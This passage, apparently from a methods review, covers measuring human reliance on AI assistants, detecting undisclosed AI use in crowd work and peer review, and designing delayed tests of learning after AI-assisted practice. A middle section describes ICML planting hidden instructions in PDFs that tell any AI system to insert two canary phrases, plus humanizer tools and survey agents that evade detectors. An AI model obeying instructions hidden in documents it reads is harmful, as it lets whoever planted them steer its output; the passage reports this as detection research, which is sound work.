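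Either ratio is easy to misread alone. Someone who switches on a random 30% of disagreements will have a relative AI reliance of about 30% and a relative self-reliance of about 70%, which looks good by itself. For anyone who switches without regard to whether the advice is good, the two ratios add up to 100%. Colin's also add up to 100%, while Nadia's add up to 155%. The excess over 100% measures how well she tells good advice from bad.

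Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among people who saw the AI's verdicts without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. This means that when they disagreed with the AI, they switched 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong, so they were mostly sticking to their first answer whether or not the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless treat the 71.9% as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice.

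A second group, which also saw which words had influenced the AI, had ratios of 38.9% and 69.5%. Their sum of 108% suggests that the group had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but the evidence is weak because each ratio has a standard error of about 3 points.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It separately measures how much worse people perform because they fail to distinguish one case from another. It compares people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task.

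A recent experiment shows why it is useful to separate following correct advice from overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised a measure of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 points because people followed correct advice more often. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference. The paper warns against taking the improvement as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

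### What the first judgment misses

Asking people to judge before they see the assistant's verdict changes their behavior, and Trattner cites research in which it reduced overreliance. This is good for users but complicates measurement, because in ordinary use Colin sees the verdict straight away and may never form his own opinion. An experiment that makes him form one measures how he behaves when he is more careful than usual. Researchers could use a separate unaided group instead, as Shaw and Nave did, but that gives only an average effect and can't show which individuals copied. Trattner proposes randomly assigning some people to see the evidence and judge before the verdict appears, and others to get the verdict first, which would at least show how much the order matters.

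The ratios also exclude every item on which the person and the assistant agree at the start, which is 11 of the 20 claims above. Schemmer and colleagues leave these out because if the first judgment, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. That's reasonable, but people may be least careful on these items. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work that found people can scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

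Leaving out cases where the person and the assistant initially agree also discards a good sign of real checking. If Nadia and the assistant both start out wrong and she ends up right, she must have changed her mind without anyone giving her the answer. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as collaboration, which they place outside the scope of their measure.

Other researchers count these items, but not always in a helpful way. Raees and Papangelis list the eight ways the first judgment, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, and show how three schemes classify them. When all three are wrong, the oldest scheme classifies the case as overreliance, even though the person may have ignored the advice and made the mistake independently. Two studies that use different schemes can therefore report different rates of overreliance for identical behaviour.

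### Agreement and beating the assistant

Some studies report how often people's final answers match the assistant's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this the agreement fraction and distinguishes it from the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the assistant's answer. Someone who never changed an answer in the example above would still agree with the assistant on 11 of the 20 claims. Even very high agreement doesn't prove copying by itself, because a perfect judge would agree with a 99%-accurate assistant 99% of the time.

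People who score higher than the assistant did not necessarily check its answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that they may have answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. A person who only matches the assistant's score may still have been checking throughout, like the imperfect checker who tied with the copier at 85%.

### Planted errors in routine work

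All of these methods are easiest to use in an experiment, where people know they are being studied. An employer could mix known errors into the normal work of people who review AI output as a job.

There is a precedent in airport security, where software inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags. The screener decides as usual whether the bag contains a threat, and the system then reveals that the item wasn't real. This gives supervisors a record of how many planted threats each screener finds. Real bombs are too rare to provide one.

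The fictional gun, though, tests whether a screener can find a threat, and a screener without an AI verdict has nothing to copy. To find out whether reviewers copy an assistant, the employer has to plant an error in the assistant's advice. In the court study's task, the employer would give a reviewer a defective file along with an assistant's report that every requirement is satisfied. If the assistant correctly flagged the defect, the employer couldn't tell whether a reviewer who also flagged it had copied the assistant.

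The planted mistakes should resemble the assistant's real ones. If they are cruder, reviewers will catch them and still miss the real ones. Someone must remove each planted mistake before it can affect a defendant or a patient. The employer should also count how often reviewers reject correct advice, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted mistake.

Measuring any one reviewer this way would be slow. Someone who handles 50 items a day, 2% of them with a planted error, would need 100 working days to complete the 100 trials that give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Pooling a team's results would be quicker but would describe the team rather than its individual members.

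Planting errors may also make people more alert, because they expect mistakes and know they will be scored on catching them. An employer might welcome that, but the catch rate then describes reviewers who know errors are being planted, and it could be lower in an office that never plants any.

### Time spent and evidence opened

Software can record which documents a person opened and for how long. These records take little effort to collect, cover every item, and don't require giving anyone wrong advice. If Colin gives his verdict three seconds after the assistant does and never opens the sports-drink trial, he almost certainly didn't check the assistant's answer.

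A longer visit is harder to interpret. Colin might skim the trial or leave it open while he does something else, and an expert might check it properly in a few seconds. The law students worked faster with the assistant, perhaps because they checked less or because its citations took them straight to the right passage.

For the sports-drink claim, a more specific and useful measure would be whether someone looked at the description of the participants before answering, since that is where the problem lies. Trattner suggests combining such records with a cut-off for answers too fast to be anything but guesses. He also suggests validating the records against independent evidence, such as what people say when asked to think aloud as they work. His proposed method for inferring from these signs whether someone checked a claim hasn't yet been validated in this way.

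Researchers also need to distinguish offering people a way to check from getting them to use it. A "view sources" button may reassure users who never click it. Trattner describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar that separated the two by giving people a sign that checking was possible, an optional check or a compulsory one. The versions that involved actually checking reduced trust in a misleading assistant. The experiment measured trust and credibility, so it doesn't show whether people became better at spotting errors.

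### Questions the verdict doesn't answer

Researchers can set a task that requires checking the evidence, rather than infer whether someone checked it. Trattner calls a task copyable if a person can complete it correctly by repeating a correct verdict. Deciding whether the trial in trained athletes supports the sports-drink claim is copyable, because the assistant's verdict, "insufficient," is the whole answer. A task is check-requiring if its answer isn't in the verdict, so the person has to examine the evidence even when the assistant is right.

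The question about which change to the sports-drink trial would change the right response is of this kind. Trattner calls it a "flip question" and offers four options, each of which leaves the findings the same:

- The participants were adults who don't exercise regularly.
- The participants were younger trained athletes.
- The trial lasted ten weeks instead of eight.
- The researchers measured performance on a cycling test instead of a running test.

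Only the change to adults who don't exercise regularly would make the evidence support the claim, and the verdict "insufficient" doesn't reveal that.

Wrong answers are informative too. Someone who picks the younger athletes has realised that the problem concerns who took part, but has applied the rule badly. Someone who picks the ten-week trial or the cycling test is looking at the wrong feature or guessing. About a quarter of random guesses will be right, so a group's score needs adjusting. If 70% answer correctly and everyone who doesn't know picks at random, about 60% knew the answer.

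Unlike wrong-advice trials, this method works even when the assistant is right, so every item can provide evidence and researchers don't have to deceive anyone or wait for rare mistakes. But Trattner's paper presents a theory with simulations, and he hasn't yet tested the questions on people. The questions also have to be written carefully, because each one needs a single change that matters and several plausible ones that don't.

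Like asking for a first judgment, a flip question changes behaviour. If Colin knows one is coming, he will read the trial, and his answer will show that he can check, but not that he normally does. (Trattner's theory is that making people check this way also teaches them more.) To measure ordinary habits, a researcher could ask the question unexpectedly, after Colin has submitted his verdict and can no longer see the evidence. He might then fail because he had forgotten what he read, so the question should come immediately and be about something that a person who had checked would probably have noticed.

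Whether people have to check the evidence themselves also depends on what the assistant displays. If it displays "insufficient, because the trial included only trained athletes", Colin can find the right option without opening the trial. In Trattner's design, the explanation comes from another source, and only after the person has answered. The question offers less protection against copying when people work at home with a browser open, because they can paste the claim, the evidence and all four options into another chatbot.

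## How can undisclosed AI use be detected?

Researchers have a record of the assistant's verdicts when they supply it themselves, but not when a paid rater, peer reviewer or remote test-taker gives the task to a chatbot in another window and presents the answer as their own. Such undisclosed use can spoil the human ratings that developers use to train AI, as well as any test meant to measure how people perform without AI.

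### How common it is

Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, took up chatbots quickly. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk summarise abstracts of medical papers. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise AI-written summaries, they estimated that workers had used AI for 33–46% of the summaries. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the share at around 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use AI, and making it more awkward to use, cut that share by about half.

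More recent figures depend heavily on where researchers recruit. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged people who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open-ended question, or who admitted using AI. This flagged 4 of 50 people (8%) on Prolific, a platform geared towards academic research, and 83.7% on MTurk. Nobody knows how many of those flagged had used AI. Some of the MTurk participants may also not have been separate people, since 40.8% had closely related internet addresses.

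Two studies looked for AI agents that complete whole surveys on their own. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) checked 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and flagged 11–16% of those on MTurk and 1% or less on every other platform. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026), between 6% and 41% of participants failed the AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

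The second study's range is still about 4% to 40% after allowing for false alarms, so its results are hard to reconcile with the first study's. Prolific funded the first study and built the detector it used. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector caught all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had. But outside researchers can't test it. For studies of judgment, the bigger worry is probably real people consulting a chatbot on the hard questions, and Gordon and colleagues found evidence of that too.

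### Reviewers who had agreed not to use it

The purpose of peer review is to get experts' judgment. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned AI in reviewing in 2025. In 2026 it assigned some reviewers to a complete ban and let others use AI to understand papers and polish their own text. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports three measurements of how well the ban worked.

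| Method | Result under the ban |
|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers admitted using AI |
| Text detector | 47.8% of reviews not classified as human-written |
| Instructions hidden in the papers | About 1.5% of reviews flagged |

The survey's figure is probably too low. Fewer than a tenth of those eligible answered, some respondents may not have admitted breaking the rules, and the organisers excluded reviewers they had already caught. The detector's figure covers a sample of reviews of papers under the ban, and includes reviews that the detector classed as a mixture of human and AI writing. The hidden instructions caught only the most careless users.

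The organisers punished only the people caught by the hidden instructions. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report removing 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. Many were reviewing because they had submitted papers, and the conference rejected 497 of those papers. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged.

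Another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), was more lenient. Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, reported that 15,899 of the reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21%, were fully AI-generated. ICLR (2025) held reviewers responsible for any errors in what they posted, whether or not they had used AI. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), ICLR would not base decisions on detectors alone and asked people who suspected AI use in a review to look for other evidence, such as made-up claims.

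### Estimating the share in a whole collection

Estimating how much of a collection AI wrote is easier than identifying which texts it wrote. Suppose a word appears in 1% of reviews from before chatbots existed and in 11% of reviews that researchers had an AI write. If it appears in 3% of this year's reviews, AI probably wrote about 20% of them, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%.

Researchers can do this with many words at once. Liang and colleagues used such a method on reviews from four conferences in 2023 and 2024, and estimated that AI had substantially modified 6.5–16.9% of the text. The method doesn't identify individual reviews as AI-written, so a few odd reviews have little effect on the result. However, it relies on people still writing as they did before chatbots, and Xu and Malkin cite evidence that people have started using words that are especially common in chatbot output.

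### Accusing an individual

A text classifier labels each text as AI-written or human-written. How far to trust an accusation based on that label depends on the classifier's error rates and on how common AI-written text is. Suppose a conference runs a classifier on 1,000 reviews, and it catches 90% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones.

| | If AI wrote 20% | If AI wrote 2% |
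|---|---|---|
| AI-written reviews flagged | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Human-written reviews flagged | 8 of 800 | About 10 of 980 |
| Share of accusations that are right | 96% | 65% |

In the second case, about one accused reviewer in three is innocent, although the detector is exactly as good as in the first.

The best commercial detectors now do better than this on clear-cut cases. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on reviews from 2017 or earlier and on AI-written reviews of the same papers. Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the human ones. GPTZero caught 95.8% and flagged 1%. The best free detector caught only about 70%. (The old reviews are public, so the commercial detectors may have seen them in training, which would flatter the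 results.)

Text that people and AI wrote together is the hardest to classify. When Saha and colleagues had an AI polish the grammar and flow of human reviews, Pangram classed 3.1% of them as AI-generated and GPTZero 3.4%. If everyone polished their reviews this way at a conference with 75,000 reviews, a 3% error rate could mean 2,250 false accusations. When an AI expanded a person's main points into a full review, Pangram labelled the result "AI" over 90% of the time. Pangram's 21% figure for ICLR therefore probably includes many reviews whose criticisms came from a person.

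People can also evade detection with "humanizer" software, which rewrites AI text to look human. It cut the share of AI-generated reviews that Pangram labelled "AI" from 100% to 44.6%, although Pangram labelled most of the rest "mixed". *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that detectors easily spot simple AI use but do little better than chance against agents that imitate a particular person throughout a survey.

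### Hidden instructions

Organisers can hide an instruction to AI systems in the document instead of studying the writing. ICML used a method from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of about 170,000 and added an instruction to the PDF, hidden from human readers, telling any AI system to include both phrases in its review.

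A reviewer who hadn't used AI would be extremely unlikely to write both phrases by accident. The organisers put the chance of any false alarm across roughly 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000, and someone checked every flagged review by hand. Finding both phrases is much stronger evidence than a classifier score, because the calculation doesn't depend on how people normally write.

A clean result is weak evidence that a reviewer did not use AI. Most models the organisers tried followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but only if the reviewer uploaded the PDF. Anyone who read and rewrote the output could remove the phrases, and the trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

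### Paste and keystroke records

A survey page can record what people type, copy and paste. Xu and Malkin caught one participant whose pasted text included "Ask ChatGPT", a label from the chatbot's screen. The participant deleted the label before submitting. Completion time was not a useful sign of AI use. Suspected AI users took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

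Paste records miss people who retype an AI's answer, and they can wrongly flag people who paste in answers they wrote themselves in another program. They also miss most AI agents. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents each complete a survey 40 times in early 2026. Paste records exposed only two, both commercial products. One hidden instruction caught all five agents that ran on a free, open-source framework in every run, but it caught none of the four commercial agents. No single check reliably caught all nine. Written answers distinguished agents from people much better than ratings or behaviour did.

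### When the answer is a rating or a click

This is a problem for studies of judgment, where the answer is often just "true", "false" or a number from one to six, with no prose to analyse. There may also be no paste to record, since clicking a button is easier than pasting an answer.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose detecting AI use from how workers agree with each other. Suppose an AI labels 100 comments as toxic, but careful readers would call 30 of them harmless. Two careful raters will tend to pick out the same comments as harmless, so their labels will match more often on the same comment than on two different comments from the 100. Two people who copy the AI will call all 100 toxic, so their labels will match equally often in both cases. The method gives credit only for the extra agreement on the same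 comment, so copiers score about zero.

The method requires researchers to have AI labels that resemble the ones workers copied. It works best against people who copy or guess on some items, and less reliably against people who blend their own view with the AI's. Copying is also hard to detect when the AI is nearly always right, because careful raters then give the same answers as the AI. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real labels with simulated cheats, not with people known to have cheated.

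Labels copied from a model can badly distort an evaluation if they become the answer key. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people labelled text with or without suggestions from GPT-4. GPT-4's F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The AI use was disclosed in that experiment, but undisclosed use could inflate a model's score in the same way.

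### Polished wording and outsourced judgment

Even a perfect text detector would show only whether a chatbot wrote the text, but what matters here is whether the person made the judgement. Suppose Nadia reads the sports-drink trial, notes that everyone in it was an athlete, and asks a chatbot to turn her notes into a neat paragraph. Colin asks a chatbot for the verdict and explains it in his own clumsy words. The detector may flag Nadia's answer and clear Colin's, although only Nadia judged the trial herself.

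Nadia's kind of use, editing or polishing her own text, was the one ICML reviewers reported most often (73.8%). But 36.5% of reviewers who were allowed limited AI use also admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking the AI for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Finding out whether the person or the AI made the judgment takes other evidence, such as questions about the material or the wrong-advice trials and first judgments described earlier.

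### What hidden use does to a withdrawal test

In a withdrawal test, hidden AI use usually makes people look better than they are. It raises the average score by

share of answers taken from AI × (AI's accuracy − accuracy those people would have had on the same items)

Suppose a group's true unaided accuracy fell from 60% before practice to 50% a month later. If people secretly take a third of their answers in the final test from an AI that is right 80% of the time, they will score 60% (two-thirds of 50% plus one-third of 80%), and the results will show no loss. If the AI is right 95% of the time, taking just 22% of the answers from it would hide the loss.

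A comparison group only partly corrects for undisclosed AI use, and only if both groups cheat to the same extent. Suppose that, unaided, people who practised without AI would score 60% and people who practised with it would score 50%. If both groups take a third of their answers from an AI that scores 80%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 7. If only the people who practised with AI do so, perhaps because they have got used to it, the gap disappears. If only the comparison group does, the gap grows to about 17 points and the study exaggerates the harm.

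### Keeping the test clean

The easiest remedy is to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this in a Prolific survey, the number of people flagged for AI use fell from 4 of 50 to none, which could easily be chance. More than a fifth of the ICML reviewers surveyed broke a ban they had explicitly agreed to. Blocking copy and paste had mixed results on MTurk. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open-ended questions.

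Platforms can also check who is taking part. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, describes bank-grade identity checks and a bot detector that was 100% accurate in the company's own tests. These measures can help keep out AI agents and duplicate accounts, but a verified person can still consult a chatbot on their phone.

The most dependable option is a supervised session on a locked-down computer, with phones put away. It costs more per person and limits the study to people who can attend, so the sample is usually smaller and less varied. Being watched may also make people try harder. A cheaper compromise would be to test a random subset under supervision and everyone else at home. If the people at home do better, hidden AI use is a likely reason, though nervousness under supervision could produce the same difference.

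Researchers who can't supervise any participants can at least calculate how much undisclosed AI use would change their conclusion. They would first score current AI models on the test. If a group scored 60%, its true unaided accuracy would be as follows.

| Share of answers taken from AI | If the AI is right 80% of the time | If the AI is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
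| 10% | 58% | 56% |
| 20% | 55% | 51% |

This takes little effort, but it gives a range instead of a single estimate. It also assumes that people would have done as well on the items they gave to the AI as on the rest. If they used AI mainly on the hardest items, their true accuracy is lower than the table shows. Dropping everyone suspected of using AI isn't a safe alternative, because those who cheat may have learned least, and removing them would make the remaining group look better than the group that started the study.

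## What should be compared once the assistant is gone?

Suppose people practise judging claims with an AI assistant, then score 65% on a supervised test without AI. That score alone doesn't show how the assistant affected their judgment. They might have scored 70% if they had practised on their own, or 55% if they hadn't practised at all.

Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, describe most of the method needed here. After two groups have practised under different conditions, researchers wait for temporary effects such as fatigue, boredom or extra motivation to wear off, then test both groups on the same or a similar task under the same conditions. Any difference that remains is probably a difference in learning.

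Trattner's protocol is the most explicit version of this design for judging claims. He acknowledges that neither delayed tests nor withdrawing the tool is new. His contribution is to define exactly what to compare and which choices researchers must state.

Everyone in this design first judges some claims without AI. The researchers then randomly assign people to one of four activities. One group sees the assistant's verdict and explanation before judging each claim. Another sees the evidence and has to commit to a judgment before seeing the same verdict. A third group practises on comparable claims without AI, and a fourth spends the same amount of time on something unrelated. Straight after practice, the two AI groups take a short test with the assistant available for some claims but not others. A week or two later, all four groups judge new claims without the assistant.

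### The two measures

The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) is the difference that one kind of practice, rather than another, makes to later unaided accuracy on new claims.

ETE(*c*, *k*; *τ*, *d*, *b*, *q*) = E[*Y*ᵢⱼ(*c*, *q*; *τ*, *b*) − *Y*ᵢⱼ(*k*, *q*; *τ*, *b*)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Y*ᵢⱼ | Whether person *i* judges new claim *j* correctly in the delayed test (1 if so, 0 if not) | Colin on the reading app |
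| *c* | The practice under study | Ten claims with the assistant |
| *k* | The comparator | Ten claims without it |
| *τ* | The delay | One month |
| *d* | How far the new claims are from the practised ones | A different subject |
| *b* | The non-AI resources people may use | Supplied evidence, no web search |
| *q* | Any other tests along the way, and their rules | None |
| E | The average over the people and new claims of interest | |

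The formula subtracts one average from another. Most of its symbols specify details such as the delay and the rules, because two studies that differ in these measure different effects, even if both call the result "the effect of practising with AI".

An ETE is the difference between two scores for the same person, but researchers can observe only one of them, because Colin can't spend the same hour practising both with and without the assistant. Groups formed by random assignment are alike on average before they practise, so researchers can compare their later scores to estimate an ETE for people like Colin, though they can't estimate Colin's own.

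The Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) is the difference that having the assistant now makes to people who have already practised with it.

TRC(*c*; *π*, *b*) = E[*Y*ᵢⱼ(*c*, *H*, 1; *b*) − *Y*ᵢⱼ(*c*, *H*, 0; *b*)]

Here *Y* is accuracy on a claim in the short test straight after practice, where 1 means the person has the assistant for that claim and 0 means they don't. *H* is the person's history up to that claim, including any earlier test claims for which they had the assistant. *π* is the rule that decides which claims come with the assistant, and the average is over the people, claims and histories that this rule produces. As before, *c* is the practice and *b* is the permitted resources.

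In the language of Salomon and colleagues, the TRC is an effect *with* the technology and the ETE an effect *of* it.

The name "Tool-Removal Cost" (TRC) is misleading, as Trattner more or less admits, because it suggests that people have lost something. A group that scores 90% with the assistant and 70% without it has a TRC of 20 points. If a better assistant raises the group's assisted score to 95%, its TRC rises to 25, even though it still scores 70% unassisted. Another group that scores 80% with the assistant and 60% without it also has a TRC of 20, but it does worse than the first group in both conditions. Researchers should therefore report both scores as well as the gap.

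### The comparison group

Even a clear decline is hard to interpret without a comparison group, a reservation Trattner raises about a four-week study by Rani and colleagues. When there is a comparison group, the result depends heavily on what that group did. Comparing practice with AI to an unrelated activity shows whether it taught people more than no extra practice would have, while comparing it to practice without AI shows whether it taught more or less than the practice it might replace.

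The right comparison depends on what people would do without the assistant. A company considering an assistant for its reviewers should compare reviewers who used it with reviewers who did the same work unaided. For people who would otherwise never check a health claim, the more realistic comparison is with people who had no extra practice.

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of comparison in an experiment with 961 American adults. Two groups checked claims with an AI system, which gave one group a verdict with its evidence and led the other through the evidence in steps. A third group read unrelated news, and a fourth investigated the claims for themselves. Ten days later, those who returned judged five new claims without the system.

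| Activity | Accuracy straight afterwards | Accuracy on new claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict with evidence | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| AI-guided steps | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Own investigation | 73.2% | 77.1% |

The AI groups had ETEs of −0.6 and −2.7 points compared with the news readers, and −16.3 and −18.4 points compared with the people who investigated for themselves. If the researchers had used only one of these comparisons, they would have found either no detectable difference from AI practice or a large disadvantage, depending on which group they chose.

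The second comparison is weaker than the first because Churina and colleagues recruited the self-investigation group later, instead of randomly assigning people to all four groups at once. Some of that group's lead may therefore reflect who took part.

Researchers also have to control what the comparison group does. If one group learns the right answers from the assistant's verdicts while the other practises without feedback, the feedback could explain any difference between the groups. Trattner therefore asks researchers to give both groups the same time, evidence, feedback and chances to revise an answer, or to treat any difference in these as part of what they are testing.

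Research on ChatGPT in education often falls short of this standard. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) re-examined the experiments behind a meta-analysis that had reported large benefits from ChatGPT. For each of 63 comparisons between a ChatGPT group and another group, they checked whether both groups had the same teaching methods, learning time and practice at the kind of task in the final test.

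Only six comparisons clearly met all three conditions. Twenty clearly broke at least one, and the published descriptions of the other 37 were too vague to tell. Among the 27 comparisons that tested learning directly and found ChatGPT ahead, only one was clearly fair. In seven of the 48 comparisons with a direct test, the ChatGPT group still had ChatGPT during the test, so those comparisons measured assisted accuracy rather than learning.

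Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, had already criticised the same meta-analysis. They argue that an effect is interpretable only if researchers describe exactly what the AI group did, describe what the control group did, and use a valid measure of learning. Only a small minority of the experiments they audited met all three requirements.

### New claims, near and far

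The *Althea* results show why the final test has to use new claims. Churina and colleagues also retested the two AI groups and the news readers on claims from the first session. The AI groups scored about 58% on these, 8 or 9 points above the news readers, but had no such lead on new claims. If the researchers had retested people only on the old claims, they would have concluded that part of the benefit lasted.

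A reworded claim isn't new either. Trattner recommends checking for overlap in wording and meaning with software, then having people review the list.

Transfer distance is researchers' term for how much new claims differ from the practised ones. Trattner distinguishes three levels, illustrated here for someone who practised on the claim about sports drinks and adults who rarely exercise.

| Distance | Relation to the practised claim | Example |
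|---|---|---|
| Near | Same subject area, similar evidence | A protein bar helps adults who rarely exercise; the trial was in athletes |
| Intermediate | Same subject area, different kind of evidence | A vitamin prevents colds; the evidence is a survey of people who chose to take it |
| Far | Different subject area, same way of checking | A reading app helps adults learning a second language; the trial was in children |

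Someone who improves only on near claims may have learned to distrust trials in athletes, but not to ask who took part in any trial. Someone who fails on far claims may know the rule but not notice that it applies. Trattner's later theory treats remembering a rule and recognising when to use it as separate problems. Testing only near claims could therefore overstate how broadly someone has learned, and testing only far claims could miss the learning altogether.

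Distance and difficulty are separate, so a cleverly misleading claim about a sports drink still tests near transfer. Each distance also needs several claims, because having 500 people judge a single far claim would show how well they judge that claim but very little about far transfer.

### The delay

A practice method that produces higher accuracy during practice can produce lower accuracy half an hour later. Schmidt and Bjork describe an experiment by Landauer and Bjork in which people learned the names of made-up people. When people recalled the same name several times in a row, they got about 95% right during practice but only 33% half an hour later. When four or five other names came between recalls of the same name, they got about 43% right during practice and 41% later.

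A half-hour wait was enough to show the difference for names but is probably too short for a skill like judging evidence. Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days, with further tests if people will use the assistant repeatedly at work or in education. A one-week test can't show that an effect lasts for months.

Each follow-up test gives people more practice without the assistant, so the result of a second test also reflects practice from the first. Researchers can test different people at each delay, or state that the later result applies to people who also took the earlier test.

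### Rules on web access

The result can depend on which other resources people are allowed to use during the test. Suppose Nadia can tell when a trial doesn't fit a claim but is bad at finding trials. She might do well with evidence the researchers supply and badly with a search engine. Every group therefore has to take the test under the same rules.

Web search complicates the comparison because search engines may show AI-written answers. The practice phase needs clear rules too. Churina and colleagues told the self-investigation group to use any websites or tools they normally would, and didn't log which ones they used. Some of those people may have asked a chatbot, so the group may not have practiced entirely without AI.

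### Rotating the claims

If everyone judges one set of claims before practice and another in the final test, a fall in accuracy from 65% to 60% may only mean that the second set was harder. Trattner recommends rotating matched sets, so that each set is the first test for some people and the final test for others. Differences in difficulty between the sets then roughly cancel out.

An ETE doesn't strictly need this, because every group can judge the same claims in the final test. But a researcher who wants to say that people got better or worse over time needs either this or another way to show that the tests were equally hard.

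### Giving and withdrawing the assistant at random

To estimate the TRC, researchers need to randomize which claims in the short test come with the assistant. Otherwise the difference between assisted and unaided claims could come from something else that changes during the session, such as tiredness or familiarity with the task.

Randomising doesn't stop one claim from affecting the next. Someone who has just read the assistant's reasoning about one trial may judge the next trial better without the assistant. The first claim in the test doesn't have this problem, so researchers could compare only people's first answers, but they would then have just one answer per person.

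The short test can also affect the final one, because it gives people in the AI groups further help. Giving the other groups an unaided version would match the number of claims, but those groups would then get extra practice at working alone. Trattner's solution is to randomly split every group again, with half taking the short test and half skipping it. The people who skip it provide an estimate of the ETE that the short test hasn't influenced. This takes many more participants, so he accepts that a smaller study may have to drop the short test and estimate only the ETE.

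### People who don't come back

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but the final test includes only the people who return. Suppose each group is half strong judges, who score 80%, and half weak ones, who score 50%. Both groups would average 65% if everyone returned. If everyone returns except half of the weak judges in the comparison group, that group will average 70%. Practice with AI will then seem to have lowered scores by five percentage points, even though it had no effect.

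Dropout is a concern in the *Althea* experiment. Only 45.8% of the self-investigation group returned, compared with 67–75% of the others, and people who enjoyed the task or were good at it may have been the most likely to come back. Churina and colleagues calculated that the group's lead would disappear if those who dropped out would have averaged 43–48% on the new claims. That seems low, since they had scored 71% in the first session, not significantly below the 76% of those who returned. But when the researchers removed roughly the top-scoring third of the returners as a worst case, the group's average fell to 63–67%, which was still ahead but no longer significantly so.

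Trattner recommends estimating the effect for everyone who was in the study at the start and showing how the estimate changes under different assumptions about the missing scores. Recruiting 25% more people than needed would keep the sample large enough if a fifth of them dropped out, but it wouldn't make those who stayed representative of those who left.

### "Verification on loan"

Trattner gives a made-up example to show how the two measures are related. In it, the TRC is 20 points, and the delayed, unaided scores are as follows.

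| Earlier activity | Delayed unaided accuracy | ETE of AI practice against it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with AI | 70% | |
| Practice without AI | 70% | 0 |
| No extra practice | 60% | +10 |

When the comparison is with practice without AI, this is the pattern Trattner calls "verification on loan". The assistant improves people's judgments while they have it, but afterwards they judge as well as if they had practised without it. Compared with no extra practice, the same people have gained 10 points, so anyone who uses the phrase should say which comparison they mean.

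The label requires evidence that the TRC is large enough to matter and that the ETE is close enough to zero not to matter. A non-significant difference isn't enough to show the second, because data that are compatible with no effect may also be compatible with a large one.

In *Althea*, for example, the news readers and the AI-verdict group differed by only 0.6 points on new claims, which was far from statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two groups were equally good. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published test statistics, runs from about −8 to +7 points, so practice with the AI verdict could have made people noticeably worse or noticeably better than reading the news did.

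To show that, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, such as 5 points. They then test two hypotheses, that the ETE is −5 or lower and that it is +5 or higher. If they can reject both at the usual 5% level, they can conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the entire 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5.

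| Estimated ETE | 90% interval | Conclusion with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 to +2 | Equivalent |
| −1 | −9 to +7 | Unresolved |
| −3 | −4.5 to −1.5 | Equivalent, though significantly below zero |
| −9 | −12 to −6 | Meaningfully worse |

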